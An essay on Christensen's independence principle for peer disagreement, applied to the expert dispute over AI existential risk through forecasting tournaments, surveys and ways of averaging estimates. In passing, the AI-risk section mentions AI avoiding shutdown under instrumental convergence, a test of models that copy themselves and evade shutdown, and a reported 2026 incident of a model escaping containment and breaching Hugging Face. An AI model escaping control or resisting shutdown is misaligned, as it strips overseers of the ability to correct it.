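This approach removes the need to separate the disputed evidence from the rest. People can set aside the direct bearing of *all* their evidence on the claim and still benefit from it indirectly. Christensen gives the example of a doctor who uses a blood test to rule out two diseases, one by simple reasoning and the other by complex statistics. She then learns she has taken a drug that impairs only complex statistical thinking. Both conclusions rest on the same test result, but she can still trust the one she reached by simple reasoning, because doctors in her condition usually get that kind of reasoning right.

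The final version of the principle also covers people who learn that their reasoning may be unreliable before they have formed an opinion, such as a pilot who knows she is short of oxygen before she looks at the fuel gauges. Suppose a person's evidence, considered directly, supports credence c in P. The person should ask how likely P is, given that a thinker like them in the relevant ways reached c, while ignoring the evidence's direct bearing on P. Their final credence should "reflect" the answer. Christensen thinks it should equal the answer, but he chose a looser word so that people who give higher-order evidence less weight could also accept the principle.

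### A trick question and a party

Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving argue that people may sometimes use their disputed reasoning to dismiss a peer. In their example, a student is taking a math test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. On a question about dice, she is about to choose C when she notices that C counts the 2 twice, so she chooses A. An equally good student tells her that the answer is C. It seems reasonable for her to think that he fell for the decoy, and her reason is the mathematics in dispute.

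Christensen agrees that she can dismiss her friend's answer but gives a different reason. She knows that she seemed to spot a decoy and that he chose the answer she had rejected. Students in that position are usually right, whatever the question. She is relying on a fact about her reasoning, as the diner does when he rejects $450. Once she has decided on this basis to trust her mathematics, she can use it to explain where her friend went wrong.

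To show which reason matters, Christensen changes the test to include as many double decoys (correct answers that look like decoys) as decoys. In past disagreements of this kind, the two students have been right equally often. Now she can't dismiss his answer, although her mathematical argument against it is the same as before. This is strong evidence that something other than that argument entitled her to dismiss his answer in the original case.

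Andrew Moon presents another set of counterexamples in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016). In one, Boris knows that Cho is reliable, and Cho tells him that Peggy is at a party. Cho adds that if Peggy is there, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Boris knows nothing else about Quinn, who then tells him that Peggy isn't at the party. Boris infers that Quinn is unreliable and ignores him. This seems reasonable, but the inference starts from the claim that Quinn denies.

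Moon responds by adding exceptions to the principle, but Christensen thinks Boris's case doesn't require any. A source known to be reliable has made a claim and warned that, if it is true, a particular stranger can't be trusted about it. The claim is still likely to be true when that stranger denies it. Boris can work this out without assuming that Peggy is at the party.

### Lord's obituary

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, objects that even if an independent reason is always available, people don't need it. Suppose a tenant knows that Adams, who used to live in her apartment, has moved out. Priscilla, who sorts mail at the post office, thinks Adams still lives there because he keeps getting mail at that address. Under the independence principle, the tenant can dismiss Priscilla's belief on the grounds that she has more evidence than Priscilla, but she can't cite the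 evidence itself, such as the fact that only she and her roommate live there. Lord finds this bizarre, and imagines a referee who stays silent when the tenant says she has more evidence but blows a whistle when she starts to list it.

One could restrict the principle to people with the same evidence. Lord replies that a philosophy professor may still correct a student's reading of a passage by pointing to the sentence that settles it, even though both have read the passage. If the principle is restricted further, to full peers, it has no uncontroversial counterexamples. But then it can't explain why the student would be wrong to dismiss the professor by simply repeating his own reading. Christensen's main argument for the principle was that it explains why this kind of dogmatism is wrong, including when non-experts dismiss experts.

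Lord also rejects the version for peers. If the tenant's roommate has all the same evidence and still believes that Adams lives with them, she can conclude from that evidence alone that something is wrong with the roommate. Lord concludes that conciliationists can't derive their view from an independence principle, and should instead explain when a person's original reasons are strong enough to justify dismissing a peer. He doesn't claim that his argument refutes conciliationism.

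Christensen answers with an example in which two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records disagree. One of them correctly predicts rain, but she can't dismiss her colleague by pointing out that the data support rain. If citing the disputed evidence directly were legitimate, she could do so here too. Since people seem entitled to dismiss a dissenter only when they also have an independent reason, Christensen infers that this reason, rather than the disputed evidence, justifies the dismissal.

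Lord could reply that the tenant's evidence is much stronger than the forecaster's. But strength alone can't explain the difference, because Alicia's evidence entails her conclusion and she still has to become less confident. Christensen therefore explains these cases better, if one accepts his verdicts about Alicia and the forecasters.

Christensen is less satisfied with his own formulations of the principle. *Formulating Independence* describes a man, Isaac, who is convinced that his country's president is a habitual liar. Isaac also loathes the president, and knows that this may distort his judgment. He should therefore estimate his own reliability, and that of the president's supporters, without relying on his opinion of the president. But his loathing is likely to distort those estimates too. It seems clear that Isaac should lower his confidence further, but Christensen doesn't know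 how to write a rule for how much further, or for where the self-doubt should stop. He ended the 2018 lecture by saying that an acceptable independence principle is necessary and that he very much hopes one is possible.

### The man in the foil hat

The principle faces a different difficulty when two people disagree about almost everything. Christensen imagines meeting a man in an aluminum foil hat who says most people are deluded. He says he saw Elvis in his morning waffle, and Elvis told him only people in foil hats can think straight. Nobody should be much troubled by his disagreement. But the man disputes nearly everything that others might use to show they are saner than he is, and the principle requires them to set all of that aside.

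On its own, however, the independence principle covers only how people should assess a dissenter. A second principle has to say what they should do with the assessment, and Christensen considers two candidates:

- **(A)** People must move toward a dissenter's belief insofar as their independent assessment *fails* to give them good reason to think they are better informed or more likely to have reasoned correctly.
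- **(B)** People must move toward a dissenter's belief insofar as their independent assessment *does* give them good reason to think the dissenter is equally well informed and equally likely to have reasoned correctly.

(A) and (B) give the same result in the restaurant, where the diner has years of evidence that his friend is as accurate as he is, but they differ when people have almost nothing neutral to go on. Under (A), someone who can't show on neutral grounds that they are more reliable than the man in the hat has to give up a large part of what they believe, whereas under (B) they can keep their beliefs, because they have no good neutral reason to think he is their equal either. Christensen chooses (B) because (A) would require everyone to have an answer to the skeptic that doesn't beg the question. In later work, he supports this choice by suggesting that people are entitled by default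 to some trust in their own thinking, which only substantial evidence should undermine.

An uncomfortable consequence of Principle (B) is that the man in the hat can use it too, since he has no neutral reason to think other people are as reliable as he is. The principle means sensible people don't have to take him seriously, but it gives him little reason to change his mind.

Some moral disagreements have a milder form of the same structure. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related moral, religious and factual questions. Elga suggests that once Ann sets all of these aside, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Ann therefore doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and has no need to move toward Beth's view.

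Christensen doubts that so little is left. Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the main arguments. He also thinks the pressure to revise should ease gradually as a disagreement widens, which is hard to explain if at some point Ann stops having any opinion of Beth's reliability. Principle (B) explains this easily, because each further disputed issue leaves Ann with a little less neutral evidence about Beth. But (B) gives Ann less freedom to keep her own view than Elga does, because she should still move toward Beth's view to the extent that what she knows about Beth gives her good reason to regard Beth as an equal.

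### Seventeen disagreements

Sometimes people do have neutral evidence about each other, and the number of disagreements adds to it. An example is Christensen's almanacs, which helped answer Kelly's case of the contrary stranger. As before, 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the bad 1% are right only 1% of the time. A reader who knows that hers is one of the good ones compares it with a stranger's.

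Christensen doesn't do the calculation, but it is simple if every claim is a yes-or-no question and the almanacs make their mistakes independently. The two can then disagree in only two ways. The chance that hers is right and the stranger's is wrong is about 2.9%, and the chance that hers is wrong and the stranger's is right is about 1.9%. So when they disagree about one claim, her confidence in her almanac on that claim should fall from 98% to about 60%. Further disagreements reverse the effect:

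| Disagreements in a row | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Her confidence in her almanac on the first claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 17 | almost 100% | 99.98% |

Two good almanacs rarely disagree, so a run of disagreements soon shows that one of them is bad, and she already knows that it isn't hers. She ends up more confident than she started, because a claim is very likely to be true if it contradicts an almanac that is almost always wrong.

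The result depends on two conditions. First, the claims have to be separate. If all 17 disagreements follow from one underlying dispute, they count as one, and her confidence should stay at about 60%. Second, she needs independent assurance that her own almanac is good. If she knew only that 99% of almanacs are good, she would have the same reason to trust the stranger's, and her confidence on every disputed claim would be 50% however many times they disagreed. The same applies to people. Someone who thinks 1% of adults have severe delusions needs to be much more than 99% sure that they aren't one of them, and this extra confidence can't come from the opinions in dispute.

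## Applying the view to the disagreement over AI existential risk

AI existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. Most researchers' estimates fall between these. In a 2023 survey, the 1,321 AI researchers who answered this question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

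What follows applies Christensen's principles to this disagreement, and the conclusions are not his.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most detailed evidence about this disagreement comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for experts on various threats to humanity and for superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

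Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. They read, made forecasts, debated online and held one-on-one video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction or an essentially permanent collapse by 2100:

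| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

The groups agreed about more than these figures suggest. Both thought AI would very probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median skeptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse within the next thousand years. The groups differed mainly over how soon AI would become dangerous, whether it would develop harmful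 goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

These are mostly disagreements about what will happen, and a larger study found the same pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. About 40% of these concerned causes and effects and 26% concerned forecasts, while only 11% concerned values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and speakers often leave their values unstated, though the researchers tried to recover unstated premises. If the researchers are right,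 at least one side is badly wrong about the world, just as at least one diner is wrong about the bill in Christensen's restaurant example.

### Are the two camps peers?

Under the independence principle, concerned researchers and skeptics can't dismiss each other on the grounds that the other side underestimates or exaggerates the danger of AI. Each side has to judge the other's reliability on grounds that don't depend on how dangerous AI is. These could include knowledge of the arguments, bias and forecasting record.

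When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in the collaboration for the best arguments on each side, each group described the other group's case much as the other group did itself. Ignorance of the other side's arguments therefore does not explain the disagreement.

Knowledge varies more among AI experts in general. Field surveyed 111 of them and found that their opinions fell into two clusters, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

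The link between familiarity with AI safety arguments and concern about AI gives concerned researchers an independent reason to discount some skeptics, but not those who spent 80 hours on the arguments. This reason is weakened by the possibility that concern also leads to familiarity, since people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to read about its dangers. The survey evidence is also limited, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the other respondents about standard machine learning.

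Both camps may also be biased. People who work for AI companies have a financial reason to believe their products are safe, and people whose jobs depend on concern about AI have a reason to believe it is dangerous. Field's respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. The average was 3.57 for industry respondents, 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Self-interest could produce this pattern, but so could people choosing careers that match what they already believe.

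Social pressure is just as hard to attribute to one side alone. The institute found many of the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously. One skeptic complained that they worked in "silos that lack ideological diversity." But superforecasters are a community too, and each camp trusted its own members. On learning that three of five named safety researchers had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs.

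Forecasting records are the most promising neutral evidence, because they can be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI achieved on four tests, while experts had given 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and experts 8.6%.

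This gives skeptics some reason to move toward the experts, particularly if their low estimates of risk depend on slow progress. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with estimates of long-term risk, so short-term accuracy doesn't show which group to trust about 2100.

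The skeptics did better on one question from the 2023 collaboration. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave 10%. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026. The participants had spent only about ten minutes on the question, so the result is weak evidence about either group's judgment, but the forecasts show that the concerned group did not always expect faster progress than the skeptics did.

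Experts and superforecasters differ little in their more recent forecasts of AI's abilities. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AI can outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

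### A test due by 2030

The participants in the collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, can acquire resources, and can avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%.

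If an evaluator reaches that conclusion, the concerned camp will have given the outcome 25 times as much probability as the skeptics did, which would be a strong independent reason to trust the concerned camp's judgment more. If none does, the skeptics will have done better, but only by having given that outcome a 99% probability rather than 75%. Based on how participants said they would respond, a positive answer would raise the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while a negative one would leave the median concerned participant's at about 23%. The researchers therefore expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

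In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The incident makes a positive answer look more likely but doesn't settle the question, which requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

### How much neutral ground is left

Principle (B) requires people to move toward dissenters to the extent that neutral evidence gives them good reason to regard the dissenters as equals. The two camps have a good deal of this evidence. They know that their opponents worked hard and understood the arguments, and that many of them had good forecasting records on other questions. They can judge each other far better than someone can judge the man in the foil hat after just meeting him.

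However, the two groups also disagree about how people should reason about the future. The skeptics distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and expect the world to change slowly. The concerned group thinks past rates of change are a poor guide to the arrival of something smarter than humans, and points out that the spread of humans drove many large mammals extinct. Both accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will wipe out humanity or that humanity will survive alongside it. Once they set these disputed views aside, they have less to judge each other by, just as Ann and Beth have less to judge each other by when they disagree about abortion.

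A skeptic could reply that their distrust of long arguments is independent of the dispute, because such arguments have often failed in other fields. This is a legitimate reason to discount the other side, much as the diner may discount a friend who is bad at sums with 7s. But the concerned camp has a similar reason, since people who expected slow change have also often been wrong, most recently about AI's performance on tests. The two sides disagree about which of these records is the better guide to AI, so neither record clearly favors one side.

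Neither camp can dismiss the other by counting their disagreements, the way the owner of a good almanac can, because many of those disagreements are not separate. Koçak and colleagues found seven points on which LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments conflict, but four of them follow from one question, whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Both camps also lack independent assurance that their own judgment of AI is good, so each could use the same argument against the other.

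Principle (B) therefore calls for a substantial move on both sides, though perhaps a smaller one than two meteorologists with equal records should make.

### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

The size of this move depends on the method for combining the two estimates. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Another common method uses the geometric mean of the odds. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25 to 1, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012 to 1. The square root of their product is about 0.017 to 1, or a probability of 1.7%.

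People who don't regard the other side as full equals can give its estimate less weight. The table shows where each camp would end up if it gave the other's estimate a weight of only 10%, alongside the result for equal weights:

| | Skeptics, giving the other side 10% weight | Either camp, giving equal weight | Concerned, giving the other side 10% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.1% | 10% | 18% |
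| Geometric mean of odds | 0.2% | 1.7% | 13% |

Christensen gives no rule for choosing between the methods. The plain average makes sense if one camp has the right estimate and the other has made a mistake, but there is no way to tell which. Someone who gives each camp a 50% chance of being right should then put the probability of catastrophe at about 10%, the average of 20% and 0.12%. The geometric mean makes sense if each estimate is off by some unknown factor, and it treats a change from 0.1% to 0.2% as a doubling rather than as a rise of a tenth of a percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues used it for a related calculation because they think of probabilities as more multiplicative than additive.

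The geometric mean also gives very confident people a lot of influence. If the median concerned participant is paired with the most confident skeptic, whose final estimate was 0.0001%, the plain average is still 10%, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.05%.

The method that explained why two doctors who agree should become more confident was to multiply the odds without taking the square root. Here it gives about 0.03%, which is lower than either camp's estimate. The method assumes a starting probability of 50%, so even an estimate of 20% counts as evidence against catastrophe. With a starting probability of 1%, it gives 2.9%, and with 0.1%, it gives 23%. The two camps disagree partly about which starting probability is right.

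With equal weights, the plain average of the two camps' estimates is about 84 times the skeptics' estimate, and the geometric mean is about 14 times. The concerned camp would have to halve its estimate to reach the plain average and divide it by about 12 to reach the geometric mean. Neither method gives 50%, because both camps' medians are far below that. A person can therefore be completely unsure which camp is right without thinking that catastrophe is as likely as not.

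Even the lower figure might matter in practice. One skeptic in the collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Whose opinions count?

Most people who wonder about AI risk belong to neither camp and know less than both. Christensen's view seems to imply that they should defer to people who know more. Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often debate AI risk, defend this kind of deference. They argue that someone who works through the arguments alone ends up with one fallible opinion when they could have drawn on many better informed ones. The 2022 tournament supports part of this argument, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

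Critics reply that nobody has established who the experts are. AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but not necessarily how to predict their effects on society. Safety researchers have studied the danger most closely, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have the best records, but mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record of forecasting the arrival of human-level AI, and that their answers change greatly with the wording of a question.

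The choice of group makes a large difference:

| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, 2026 | Nearly the same question | About 50% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

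The third row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and describes a less extreme outcome than the other two. Some headline figures cover much less severe outcomes than any of the three. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as catastrophic. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and a different audience might have given a very different estimate.

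Asking more sources doesn't necessarily help resolve the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 AI models the 2023 survey's question. The models' agreement with each other is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text, including text by people on both sides of the dispute.

The critics have a good argument against deferring to any single group, but it doesn't follow that people may keep their own opinions. Someone who can't tell whether safety researchers or superforecasters are more reliable usually has even less reason to think they themselves are more reliable than both. That person can instead divide their trust among several groups, as long as they don't choose the groups based on which answers they like.

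### Impressions and beliefs

If everyone defers, however, it becomes hard to know what anyone has worked out for themselves. Suppose Ana studies the arguments and puts the risk at 20%. Ben studies them and gets 0.12%, but after talking to Ana he averages their figures and tells people 10%. Cara then hears 20% from Ana and 10% from Ben, and averages them to 15%. She thinks she has given their judgments equal weight, but Ana's has received three quarters of the weight because Ben's figure already included it.

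To prevent this, some people who discuss AI risk report two numbers. Their independent impression is what they would believe from the evidence and arguments if they ignored other people's opinions. Their all-things-considered belief takes those opinions into account. If Ben had reported his impression of 0.12%, Cara could have given his estimate and Ana's equal weight.

The practice fits well with Christensen's view. Under his final version of the independence principle, a person also starts with the credence that their evidence directly supports, and then judges how far to trust it. Reporting both numbers lets researchers keep developing and defending an unpopular argument, which may benefit the field, without being more confident in its conclusion than they should be. When they make decisions, they should use the all-things-considered belief, since it reflects everything they know.

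People can't fully separate their own impressions from their colleagues' views. Someone who has spent years among colleagues who put the risk at 25% may find 25% natural without realizing how much of that impression came from them. Surveys seldom help, because respondents tend to give only a single figure. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave the probability they "put on" catastrophe, and some may have reported their own impression while others had already adjusted for their colleagues' views. Averaging the answers may therefore count some opinions more than once.
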